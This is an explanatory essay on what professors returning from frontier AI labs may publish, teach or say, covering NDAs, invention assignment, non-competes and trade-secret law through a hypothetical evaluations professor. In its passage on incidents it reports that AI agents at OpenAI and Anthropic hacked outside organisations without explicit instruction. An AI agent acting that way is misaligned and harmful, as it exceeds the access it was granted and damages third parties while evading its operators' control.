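# What professors may publish, teach and say after working at a frontier AI lab

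## Professors inside frontier labs and the knowledge they bring back

A growing number of university professors take leave to work on AI safety at the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Those companies ask them to sign confidentiality agreements, which generally stay in force after the job ends. A professor who returns to campus therefore knows things that she may not be free to publish, teach or mention to a colleague. What she must keep confidential depends on her contracts, trade-secret and whistleblower law, and her university's rules about research and theses.

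A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples, and Meta is often included. Despite the name, these labs are businesses that sell access to their models, and their safety teams work inside a much larger commercial effort. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that urges engineers to stay away from frontier labs, describes their main output as research that makes the models more capable.

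Those teams test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and investigate failures. Safety knowledge is what a lab knows about its models' dangers, failures and safeguards, and about how it makes decisions on them. Much of this is hard to learn anywhere else. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists testing a model against a specific threat among the kinds of research that gain most from a lab's models and infrastructure. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, said she joined Google DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research needs, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. OpenAI's researchers also use models months ahead of the best ones available to the public, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay with Bharat Chandar.

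### Two employers with opposite habits

A leave of absence suspends a professor's teaching and other duties for a set period, commonly a year or two, and keeps the post open. Many of the professors who recently moved to AI labs have not resigned from their universities. Tiku (2026) reported in the Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who joined Anthropic, and Alexander Imas, who joined Google, were all on leave. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, was also on leave from his post at Duke.

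A professor on leave keeps her university title and doctoral students while the company pays her and directs her daily work, so it can be hard to tell in which role she is speaking. Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July 2026, within two months of being hired by Anthropic. Anthropic told Tiku that he serves on it as an independent expert.

Universities expect research to be published unless someone gives a reason to withhold it, while companies keep information internal unless someone with the authority to release it does so. Semafor observed in February 2024 that AI academics hired from universities by technology companies had kept publishing for years, but that less came out as the technology's commercial value became clear. OpenAI had just launched Sora, its text-to-video tool, with few details of how it was built. According to one estimate cited by 爱范儿, academics who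 move to companies for the long term now publish about 65% fewer papers.

Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT, the big corporate labs often let established academics keep a university post at least part-time. These academics could then teach and train graduate students while doing research for the company. Professors disagree about whether such arrangements have become rarer. A professor who splits the week this way must constantly separate what belongs to the company from what belongs to the university, and presumably gets used to it. A professor on full-time leave puts this off until they return, and then has two years of work to sort through.

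The university's case for granting leave rests largely on professors bringing back what they learn. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes an ideal cycle in which academics go into industry, gain experience and insight, and bring both back to the classroom. But he doubts that the cycle will last. According to 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, Gonzalez expects most colleagues who went to AI labs on leave to stay in industry, because it would be very hard to give up the labs' resources and go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students. There is some support for this in a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States and found that roughly 70% of those who changed sector were still at companies five years later, as 爱范儿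 reports. That figure includes people who resigned as well as people on leave, so it probably understates how many professors on leave come back.

Gonzalez's cycle also depends on a returning professor being able to talk about her work there. Some students told The Atlantic that courses had stopped because the professor was on leave at an AI company, 爱范儿 notes. How much students gain when she returns depends on how much of her experience she is allowed to share. The public has a stake too. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organisation on AI and work, told Tiku that it would be a loss if the new recruits could not speak freely. "There isn't an endless bench of experts" who know the technology well and whom the public trusts, she said.

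### How many professors work at the labs

In a rough count in 2026, The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, as 爱范儿 reported in July. The count indicates only the rough scale. It includes both professors on leave and people who gave up their posts, and it covers every field, so the number who do safety work and intend to return must be much smaller.

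Even so, 80 is a lot by past standards. A study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, summarised in the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, found 211 departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 to industry jobs and 62 to found startups. That is about 14 a year across all companies. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 80 is a count of people present rather than departures, but it covers only four employers. The hiring has also spread well beyond computer science. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, has said she worries about losing faculty to frontier labs, and two of the school's professors, Jones and Andrew Hall, are away this year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

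The most prominent safety researcher among the 2026 recruits is Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. In July, minutes after winning the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, he told a press conference that he would soon start work in OpenAI's "safety division", Tiku reported. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, a Wall Street Journal profile (Cohen, 2026), reports that he turned from number theory to safety because he is so worried about the dangers of AI, and that he hopes to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics in his safety work. He told the Toronto Star that for him the best place to work on safety is inside a machine-learning lab, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*.

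BetaKit also wrote that Tsimerman was leaving the university, but the Post and the Journal both call it a leave. A professor on leave remains a member of the faculty and expects to come back under its rules. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, confirmed the leave in September and reported that Tsimerman is also scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people who develop the most advanced models. If those visits involve confidential material, many more academics will soon face a version of the same problem.

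### Six kinds of safety knowledge

A lab's knowledge about safety includes at least six kinds of information: published findings, unpublished results, know-how, incidents and evaluation details, internal decisions, and details that would help an attacker. Treating them all alike makes it too easy to judge the lab's secrecy as either sinister or obviously sensible.

Anyone may repeat what labs publish, including papers, reports on new models and figures about their own work. Frazier cites OpenAI's published estimate that its AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. The figure matters for safety because AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time available to deal with its dangers. A professor who worked on such an estimate would also know how the team arrived at it and which other versions it considered, and those details may not be public.

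Labs also have results that they do not release. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry had forbidden them to publish. Carson is not hostile to the industry. He now chairs a political spending group supported by Anthropic and employees of leading AI firms, and he said he did not really blame the companies. But he named no firms, and his remark does not show how often this happens. He was also talking only about policy papers. Labs might be more or less willing to publish a technical result, such as a measurement showing that a safeguard stops working in long conversations.

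Know-how is harder to identify, because people carry most of it in their heads. Someone who tests models for a living learns how to prompt them so that a test captures their full ability, how many attempts to allow, and when a low score means that the test is broken. Know-how also includes knowledge of what was tried and did not work, which lawyers call negative know-how. If a team spends four months trying to train away a model's ability to write malicious software and fails, anyone who hears about the failure can avoid repeating the work. According to 爱范儿, records of failures now rarely leave a company's servers, and neither do training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

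Incidents are events in which a model or a safeguard went wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents running inside the company had hacked outside organisations without explicit instruction, as BetaKit reported. Before the disclosures this was inside knowledge, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar incidents remain undisclosed. Evaluation details include the questions in a test, the score that would trigger stronger safeguards, and the number of runs behind a reassuring result. They belong in the same group as incidents because they often raise the same worry, that something went wrong and nobody outside heard about it.

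Knowledge of a lab's internal decisions includes who knew about a risk, who objected and why the company went ahead anyway. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in 2024 that chief executive Sam Altman had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). Directors who later joined the board disputed her criticism. Outsiders could not easily settle the matter because the evidence was in the company's records and a few people's memories.

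The last kind is information that would help an attacker, such as the exact wording that gets past a model's safeguards or an unfixed weakness in the computers that store the model's weights. The company's interest in keeping this information secret mostly matches the public's.

A single event can fall under several of these headings. For example, the fact that agents broke into outside organisations is an incident. The security hole that an agent used could help an attacker, at least until someone repairs it. How long managers waited before telling anyone falls under internal decisions, and whatever the engineers learned about preventing a repeat is know-how. A professor who was there would know all of this and would have to sort it into these categories before she said anything.

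### One professor's plans

A hypothetical professor of computer science has tenure at an American university and a small group of doctoral students. A frontier lab hires her to lead its dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. On her first day she signs the papers the company gives her. She stays for two years and leaves on good terms, keeping some vested equity, meaning company shares she has already earned. She then returns to her university, which is perhaps the only unusual thing about her case.

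She returns with six plans. A different rule governs each of them.

1. She wants to state how much computing power one of the lab's models took to train. The first obstacle is her nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract promising not to reveal, and usually not to use, information that it defines as confidential.

2. One of her doctoral students is about to spend a year on a method that she saw fail at the lab, and she wants to say so. Trade-secret law bears on this even if her contract is silent. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law sets it apart from general skill and knowledge, the expertise that a worker gains on the job and may lawfully take elsewhere.

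3. She would like to write an op-ed arguing that the lab puts product launches ahead of safety. She can do this without revealing a single confidential fact and still break a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise a company, even with true or public facts. Clauses of this sort caused a public dispute at OpenAI in 2024.

4. She began a paper at the lab and wants to finish and publish it. That brings in prepublication review, a requirement that an employer clear a paper, talk or post before it appears.

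5. She knows of an incident that the lab never disclosed, and she thinks that somebody outside should hear about it. Her report may count as a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from contract claims or retaliation, if she makes it to the right recipient. A journalist and a regulator may not be equally safe choices.

6. She plans a graduate seminar on evaluations. Her university's rules come into play here, including any openness policy, a rule that research and theses done there must be free to be discussed and published. A student who builds a thesis on something from the seminar will need that freedom.

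The rules overlap. The computing figure in the first plan could be both a trade secret and confidential under her contract, and one slide in the seminar could break her NDA even if the university welcomes the course.

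## Nondisclosure agreements: what the professor has promised

On her first day at the lab, the professor signed an agreement covering almost everything she would learn there. Frontier labs seldom publish these agreements, but parts of two are public. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in federal court in California, and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces the main terms that every employee must accept. The other text is a release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing employees, which includes a paragraph restating their duty of confidence. OpenAI has since dropped other parts of that release, so it is evidence of what the company asked for in 2024 and not necessarily of what it asks for now.

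### What counts as confidential

The xAI agreement defines confidential information as "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to the company. This definition is circular, so its meaning comes mostly from the examples that follow. They include trade secrets and source code, but also ideas, know-how, discoveries and techniques. A catch-all adds any other non-public information that a competitor could use to the company's disadvantage. The list in OpenAI's release is just as long and includes policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies".

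Both definitions are wider than the legal meaning of a trade secret. Under OpenAI's wording, for example, private business information can qualify even if it has no commercial value. The definitions cover nearly all of the professor's unpublished safety knowledge. Both include know-how. An undisclosed incident probably falls under xAI's catch-all, because a rival's sales team could use it. An argument among managers about whether to delay a launch seems to fall under OpenAI's "practices" or "operational procedures". Neither definition distinguishes between facts that would help a competitor build a better model and facts that would only embarrass the company.

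### Telling, using and keeping

The xAI agreement forbids employees to disclose, use or publish confidential information unless their work requires it or a company officer expressly authorises it. Telling one colleague confidential information over lunch is disclosure, as is publishing it in a journal. The separate ban on using the information may be harder for an academic to follow than the ban on disclosure.

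Her second plan, to warn a doctoral student off a method that she saw fail, shows why. If she tells him about the failure, she discloses what she knows. If she just suggests a different topic without mentioning the lab, she discloses nothing, but she arguably uses confidential information to run her research group. The promise covers that too, although the lab would find it very hard to detect and even harder to prove, since professors often steer students away from topics on a hunch. OpenAI's release is worded more strictly, barring use or disclosure of proprietary information "or anything relating to it" without written consent from the chief operating officer.

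Neither agreement sets an end date for the duty of confidentiality. xAI's duty applies "during and after" employment, and OpenAI's applies "at all times". NDAs between two companies often lapse after a few years, which makes sense in a field where technical information ages quickly. But under these employee agreements, a figure about a model the lab retired long ago stays confidential until it becomes public.

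xAI employees also promise that when they leave, they will return all documents, notes and devices that contain confidential information, along with every copy. Anyone who has stored such information on a personal computer or e-mail account must give the company a usable copy, permanently delete the original and let the company check the system. The company may also require departing employees to sign a certificate saying that they have searched diligently and returned everything.

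This is awkward for a professor who kept her university account during her leave, as one with doctoral students almost certainly would. If she once sent lab slides to that account, the lab could ask to inspect a system that also holds student records and colleagues' unpublished work. The university may well refuse, and then she cannot give the access she promised. The simplest protection is to keep all lab material out of university accounts, though that is hard to do for two years.

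### Who owns her ideas

Confidentiality agreements at technology companies usually also include an assignment of inventions, which transfers ownership of what an employee creates to the company. xAI's agreement counts ideas, discoveries and "works of authorship" as inventions, so it could cover a draft paper as well as a patentable device.

Several American states, including California, limit these transfers. ELInfoNet's *Confidentiality & Invention-Assignment Agreement*, a sample form for employers, exempts inventions that an employee develops entirely on her own time and without the company's equipment or confidential information. But the exemption does not cover inventions that relate to the company's business. Suppose the professor is at home on a Sunday, reading her student's draft, and thinks of a new way to test models. The lab has a claim to the idea because she works on testing models,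 so it relates to the lab's business.

Her university may also have a claim, because many universities require faculty to assign inventions to them. The wording of the two agreements can then decide who owns the invention. In the 1980s a Stanford researcher who had already agreed to assign his inventions to the university visited the biotechnology company Cetus to learn a laboratory technique, and signed a form there that assigned them to the company. Cetus's claim prevailed because its form transferred the inventions at once, while Stanford's contract was only a promise to assign them in the future. The US Supreme Court left that result standing in Stanford v. Roche (2011).

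A professor can address this before she starts by listing the inventions she has already made. OpenAgreements' *Employee IP and Inventions Assignment Agreement*, another template, has a space for them, with "None listed" as the default entry. An academic with ten years of half-finished projects should probably replace that default.

### What the promise leaves free

NDAs commonly exempt information that is already public or becomes public through no fault of the signer, information she lawfully receives from someone who owes the company no secrecy, and information she develops independently. The OpenAgreements template exempts public and lawfully received information but does not mention independent development. OpenAI's exit release lists no exemptions, but it leaves in force the agreement employees signed when they joined, which may contain some.

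A missing exemption for independent development matters to a professor whose research group works on the same problems as the lab, though it hardly affects an engineer who moves into an unrelated trade. If a group at another university reinvents one of the lab's methods and publishes it, the professor may read, cite and teach the paper, but if her own students reinvent the method, the lab can ask whether she nudged them toward it. Dated notes showing that a student designed the experiment would help her. Staying out of the early decisions would also help, although thesis supervisors normally take part in them.

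A residuals clause would remove much of this difficulty. It lets a person use whatever she retains in unaided memory from confidential information she had legitimate access to. Companies that share technical plans while negotiating a deal sometimes agree to one, since neither can erase its engineers' memories. The clause normally excludes anything memorised on purpose, and it does not license patents or copyrights. Some versions permit use but forbid disclosure, which would let the professor steer her student to another topic but not tell him why.

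Neither the terms that xAI quotes in its lawsuit nor OpenAI's release contains a residuals clause, and there seems to be no public example of a frontier lab granting one to its staff. A lab would have an obvious reason to refuse, because even though a person cannot memorize a model's weights, she can easily remember a training figure, a test threshold or that a whole line of research failed.

### What the lab can do about a breach

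Under the xAI agreement, employees accept that any actual or threatened violation would cause the company "immediate and irreparable injury". This wording is meant to make it easier for xAI to get an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Courts usually want evidence that money could not repair the harm, and they often require the company to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. xAI's employees also agree that the company need not post a bond. A judge does not have to accept either point just because an employee signed the agreement.

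The case against Li shows how quickly a court can act. xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files to a personal system after accepting a job at OpenAI, three days before he resigned from xAI, and that he later admitted it in writing. Five days after xAI sued, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to surrender his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days of forensic examination (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). It also barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of its information. The order was set to expire five weeks later unless the court extended it, and it did not decide whether xAI's allegations were true.

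The professor has copied nothing, so her position is much better than Li's. A lab that objected to her plans would more likely seek an order against one talk or one paper, or send a lawyer's letter. A lab could also apply financial pressure. If OpenAI proved a breach, its release entitled it to recover what the employee had received under the agreement, including vested equity, plus its legal fees. In May 2024, however, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity. The release also sent most disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, which may be one reason there are so few public rulings on what lab NDAs forbid.

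The NDA binds only the people who signed it. A student who hears something from the professor has promised the lab nothing, and neither has her university. The lab would have to rely on trade-secret law against them, and showing interest in someone's old job is not enough to make them liable. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's separate trade-secret suit against OpenAI for the second time, reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A colleague who asks the professor how things were at the lab is therefore fairly safe legally, but she has to be careful with her answer.

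### Non-competes, paid notice and the return to campus

An NDA restricts what the professor does with information, wherever she works. A non-compete limits where she can work, usually by keeping her away from rivals for a set period after she leaves. During a notice period, which comes before the job ends, she is still the company's employee, even if it pays her to stay at home, which the British call garden leave.

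Google DeepMind has reportedly used both non-competes and garden leave. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes restrictions lasting months for some staff and a year of paid garden leave for some senior researchers, who could not take other roles during it. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now works at Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and non-competes. He has an interest because he recruits for a rival, but Google did not deny using non-competes. It told Business Insider that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used such clauses selectively.

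The reports concern people who wanted to join companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. Garden leave could be the bigger obstacle for a professor returning to her university, because it normally rules out any other job, not just one with a competitor. If her university leave lasts two years and her notice period is one year, she has to resign from the lab halfway through her leave or ask it to release her early.

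Whether a university is a competitor depends on how the contract defines the word. Most universities do not sell access to AI models, and a lab would struggle to show that it needs protection from a lecture course. The answer is less certain for a university institute that trains its own large models or that a rival lab funds. A restriction can also extend beyond competitors themselves. The order against Li stopped him from discussing generative AI with any employee, consultant or customer of an xAI competitor. Many universities buy ChatGPT licences for their students and are therefore customers of OpenAI. An order in those terms, read literally, could stop a professor from discussing her own subject with her department.

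The question makes little difference under the NDA, however. She promised not to disclose confidential information to anyone not authorized to receive it, and competitors as well as students can read a published paper.

### When courts refuse to enforce a clause

California law voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, so nearly all employee non-competes are unenforceable there. The state has since extended the rule to agreements made elsewhere. According to TechRepublic, some of DeepMind's British researchers considered moving to California for that reason.

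The same rule can defeat a confidentiality clause. In Brown v. TGS Management (2020), a trading firm's contract with a former employee defined confidential information so broadly that it covered practically anything usable in, or related to, securities trading. A California appeal court found that these terms would permanently bar him from working in his field, and held them void because they amounted to a non-compete.

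*Brown* would help the professor if her old lab argued that its NDA covered everything she knows about evaluating language models, because she could not do her job without that knowledge. It would help her much less with her first plan, to state how much computing power one model took to train, because she can work as a computer scientist without revealing that number. The case protects a person's ability to practise a profession but gives no general right to publish. Most of her disputes with the lab would probably be over particular facts, where the case would help her little.

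English courts, unlike California's, enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest of the employer. The Supreme Court held in Tillman v Egon Zehnder (2019) that a judge may delete the words that make a clause too broad, if the rest needs no rewriting and the clause's overall effect does not change much. In the leading case on confidentiality, Faccenda Chicken v Fowler (1986), the Court of Appeal held that once a job ends, the duty implied by law protects only trade secrets and information of similar sensitivity, not everything the employee had to keep confidential while working there. The courts have not fully settled how much further an express clause can go. A DeepMind employee in London therefore has a decent argument that she may use ordinary know-how after she leaves, but she cannot count on escaping a non-compete as she could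 in San Francisco.

Ontario has banned most non-competes since October 2021, with an exception for senior executives. The ban concerns work after employment ends, so it probably does not apply to paid notice, and it does not affect confidentiality clauses. Canadian courts are also reluctant to fix a badly drafted restraint. In Shafron v. KRG Insurance Brokers (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to rewrite an ambiguous non-compete to make it reasonable.

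Which of these laws applies depends on both the contract and where she does the work. OpenAI's release specified California law. A Toronto professor who spends her leave at a San Francisco office will probably come under California's rules. If she works for the same company from Toronto, she can expect Ontario's employment statute to apply whatever the contract specifies.

### A training figure, before and after publication

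We can use a real disclosure to test the professor's first plan. Suppose she left Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, knowing roughly how many arithmetic operations it took to train each of that year's models.

On 3 December this was confidential. Labs usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), so a catch-all like xAI's would cover them. She could not give the numbers to a class. She also could not say that outside estimates were too high, because that would reveal that the true numbers were lower. She could mention that such estimates existed, but repeating one she knew to be wrong as though she believed it would mislead her students, and it would be better to say nothing.

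The secrecy was bad for public policy because it limited what the professor could tell legislators. Anthropic had described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. If a legislator had asked her whether that threshold would catch the most capable models, she would have known that it missed most of her own lab's releases that year, but she could not have said so unless whistleblower law protected her answer. She could have mentioned only that Anthropic had been recommending a threshold one-tenth as high since June.

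On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He noted that labs rarely share such data. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the disclosure hurt the company competitively but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy, IT之家 reported. He added that regulation based on the 10²⁶ threshold had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

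From 5 December the NDA no longer stops her from repeating any of this. She can put the statement on a slide and argue that it undermines laws based on computing power. She can also use the other numbers Kaplan released. For example, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. These scores are a good way to show a class how much the later stages of training contribute.

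But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and the statement includes no figure for any particular model. Outsiders began to guess within a day. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that the news weakened proposals for international agreements based on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models might still have exceeded 10²⁶. He also halved his estimate for the Opus 4 series, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. Nesov could speculate freely because he was using public information. The professor can cite his estimate and attribute it to him, but if she called it a good guess or corrected it, she would be disclosing something that Anthropic has not released.

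The methods that made the training so efficient are even more sensitive. Anthropic let the nonprofit evaluator METR examine how far AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. The known employee terms from xAI and OpenAI include no similar right. The professor can decline to answer a question about how Anthropic trained Fable, but if she tells an audience that her opinion rests on figures they cannot see, she may already be hinting at those figures.

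## Trade secrets and the expertise a professor may keep

Trade-secret law would restrict what the professor says about the lab even if she had never signed an NDA or a court had invalidated hers. It can also apply to people who promised the lab nothing, such as her students and co-authors. But it covers much less information than a typical NDA, and it lets her use the skills she gained on the job.

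### The federal test

Section 1839 of title 18 of the United States Code, *Definitions* (2021), defines a trade secret for both companies' civil suits and criminal prosecutions. Information qualifies if it is of a type the law covers, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because it is secret. Nearly every state has a similar statute.

Almost any type of information can be a trade secret, including financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, and it can be in any form. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, explains that facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets if they meet the rest of the definition. The professor may therefore have taken trade secrets even though she took no files when she left.

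Frontier labs can usually show that they took reasonable measures to protect their secrets. When xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets, it pointed to its employee agreements, multi-factor logins, monitoring of unusual downloads and the small number of people with access to its model code, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. The precautions need not be perfect. The Ninth Circuit notes that prosecutors in a criminal case do not have to prove that nobody ever disclosed the secret. But a lab that described one of its test thresholds at an open workshop would struggle to claim that threshold as a trade secret afterwards.

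Economic value is the hardest part of the test to apply to safety knowledge. The information must have actual or potential value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the statute referred to "the public" rather than to people who could profit from the information. Under the current test, a technique that engineers at every rival lab already use is not a trade secret, even if no university researcher has heard of it.

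A company that claims a trade secret must also prove that others could not easily have discovered it. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned Comet Technologies' $40 million verdict against XP Power because the trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered (Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*).

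It is lawful to know a trade secret, but not to acquire one by improper means, or to disclose or use it without consent after learning it in circumstances that create a duty of secrecy. An employee who handles confidential material normally owes that duty because of her job, regardless of what she signed. Telling a class counts as disclosure, and she can be liable in a civil suit even if she makes no money from the secret. A criminal conviction for theft of trade secrets also requires, among other things, an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner. Federal law gives immunity for certain confidential reports to officials and lawyers, which is relevant to her plan to report the undisclosed incident.

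### The skills she may take with her

Courts have long held that general skill and knowledge belong to the worker, even if the employer paid for the training. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, the "personal skills, talents, or abilities" that an employee develops at work are not trade secrets. Without this rule, an experienced engineer who changed jobs could not use most of the skills and knowledge that make her employable.

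An employee's skill and her employer's secret information are mixed together in her head. Courts mostly separate them by asking how specific the information is, whether others in the field know it, whether the employee brought it to the job and how much the employer spent on developing it. In Wexler v. Greenberg (1960), a chemist developed formulas for a company that made cleaning products, then left and used them at a new employer. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court let him keep using them. It reasoned that the formulas came from his own skill, because he had derived them by making routine changes to competitors' products, with little research spending or supervision from the company.

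The professor can make a similar argument about some of her methods, because she was already an expert on evaluations when the lab hired her. However, the lab could answer that she developed them with its unreleased models, a large computing budget and a team of engineers, which is much more support than the chemist had. If she had published an early version of a method before her leave, she could at least show what she already knew before joining the lab.

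Her testing work shows roughly where the line falls. She may teach students that a model's score tends to rise if it gets several attempts, and how to recognise when a software fault has caused low scores, because any good evaluator learns these things. The exact number of attempts the lab allows before it calls a model safe is a fact about the lab, and she does not need it to practise her profession. Her sense of which prompting tricks work best on large models, gained from watching dozens of tests, falls in between. It is experience if she can express it only as advice, but it starts to resemble the lab's data if she could write it down as a ranked list with measured gains.

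A compilation of public information can be a trade secret if someone has combined it in a novel way, according to the Ninth Circuit. Suppose the professor assigns her seminar eight published papers on safeguards, and they describe the eight methods that the lab found effective after trying sixty. The selection arguably reveals the result of the lab's experiments, even though each paper is public. She could avoid the problem by choosing papers for their influence or clarity, as any other teacher would, and by including some whose methods she knows did badly.

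### Inevitable disclosure

A company might argue that a court should keep a former employee out of a new job because she cannot do it without using the company's secrets. Lawyers call this argument inevitable disclosure. It comes mainly from *PepsiCo, Inc. v. Redmond* (1995), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

William Redmond had worked at PepsiCo for ten years and was a general manager there. *Locating Inevitable Disclosure's Place in Trade Secret Analysis*, a law review article, recounts that in late 1994 he accepted a job with Gatorade, which competed with PepsiCo's sports drink All Sport. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete, yet an appeals court upheld an order that kept him from working for Gatorade for six months. Seyfarth's *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005) explains that PepsiCo did not have to prove he had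 misused anything. It only had to show that the new job would "inevitably lead him to rely on" PepsiCo's secrets, because he knew its business strategy. The trial judge had also found that Redmond was not candid about his move, which probably hurt his case.

California rejected this theory in Schlage Lock v. Whyte (2002). Schlage's former sales executive had joined one of its main competitors and attended key meetings at Schlage after accepting the new position, according to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*. The facts were at least as unfavorable to him as Redmond's were to Redmond, and he too had signed only a confidentiality agreement. FindLaw calls the ruling the first published California decision to reject inevitable disclosure. The court reasoned that the doctrine would turn a promise of confidentiality into a non-compete after the fact. Mondaq's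 *How Far Can Employers Go To Protect Their Trade Secrets* traces the rejection to the same California statute that makes most employee non-competes void. A company suing under California law therefore has to show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used its secret, or is threatening to. It can't win just by showing that a former employee knows the secret and has a new job where it would be useful.

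Federal law takes a middle position. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies bring civil suits in federal court, but a judge may not issue an injunction under it that stops a person from taking a job. The judge may set conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows. A company can still sue under the law of a state that accepts inevitable disclosure.

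The doctrine fits a returning professor badly, even at a university in Chicago. Redmond would have made pricing and marketing decisions in competition with the company whose plans he knew, whereas a professor who teaches and supervises theses is not competing with the lab for customers. Consulting is riskier. Many universities let faculty spend a day a week on outside work, and if she used that day to help a rival lab design the same kind of evaluations, her position would be much closer to Redmond's.

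### Does safety knowledge have economic value?

A training recipe, meaning the data, settings and sequence of steps that produce a model or a safeguard, is the easiest case. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) lists model architectures, training data and optimisation methods among the usual secrets of AI companies. A competitor who learned such a recipe could skip months of expensive experiments. This is true of safety recipes too, and Beck Reed Riden report that xAI included its "proprietary safety tuning protocols" among the secrets it accused OpenAI of taking. The best argument against protection is that the main ingredients are often in published papers and that labs tend to converge on similar methods. This argument is strong for a general approach but weak for exact settings. A court would probably treat a current recipe as a trade secret, and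 be less sure about one for a model that the lab has retired.

It is harder to say whether an evaluation result is a trade secret. Suppose the professor's team found that a model gave novices substantial help with one step in making a pathogen. The lab could say that competitors would learn from the result how capable its next model is and which tests are worth running. xAI's list of secrets also included confidential performance metrics. The professor could reply that nobody can build a better model from a score, and that anyone can run a similar test once the model is on sale. Her second point does not apply to an unreleased model or an internal version without safeguards, because outsiders cannot test either. So a result might be a trade secret in March and stop being one in June, when the model is released, though her NDA would cover it in both months unless the result itself became public.

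When a lab keeps a failure mode secret, such as a safeguard that stops working in long conversations, it benefits in two ways. First, competitors with similar designs can't use the finding to check their own products, which is the sort of advantage that trade-secret law protects. Second, customers don't know that the product is faulty. A judge may well be reluctant to protect this second benefit, because it depends on keeping buyers ignorant of a defect. The professor can also argue that ordinary users could discover the failure by talking to the model for long enough. Her position is weaker if she explains what causes the failure or how the lab fixed it, because users cannot see either, and both would save a competitor work.

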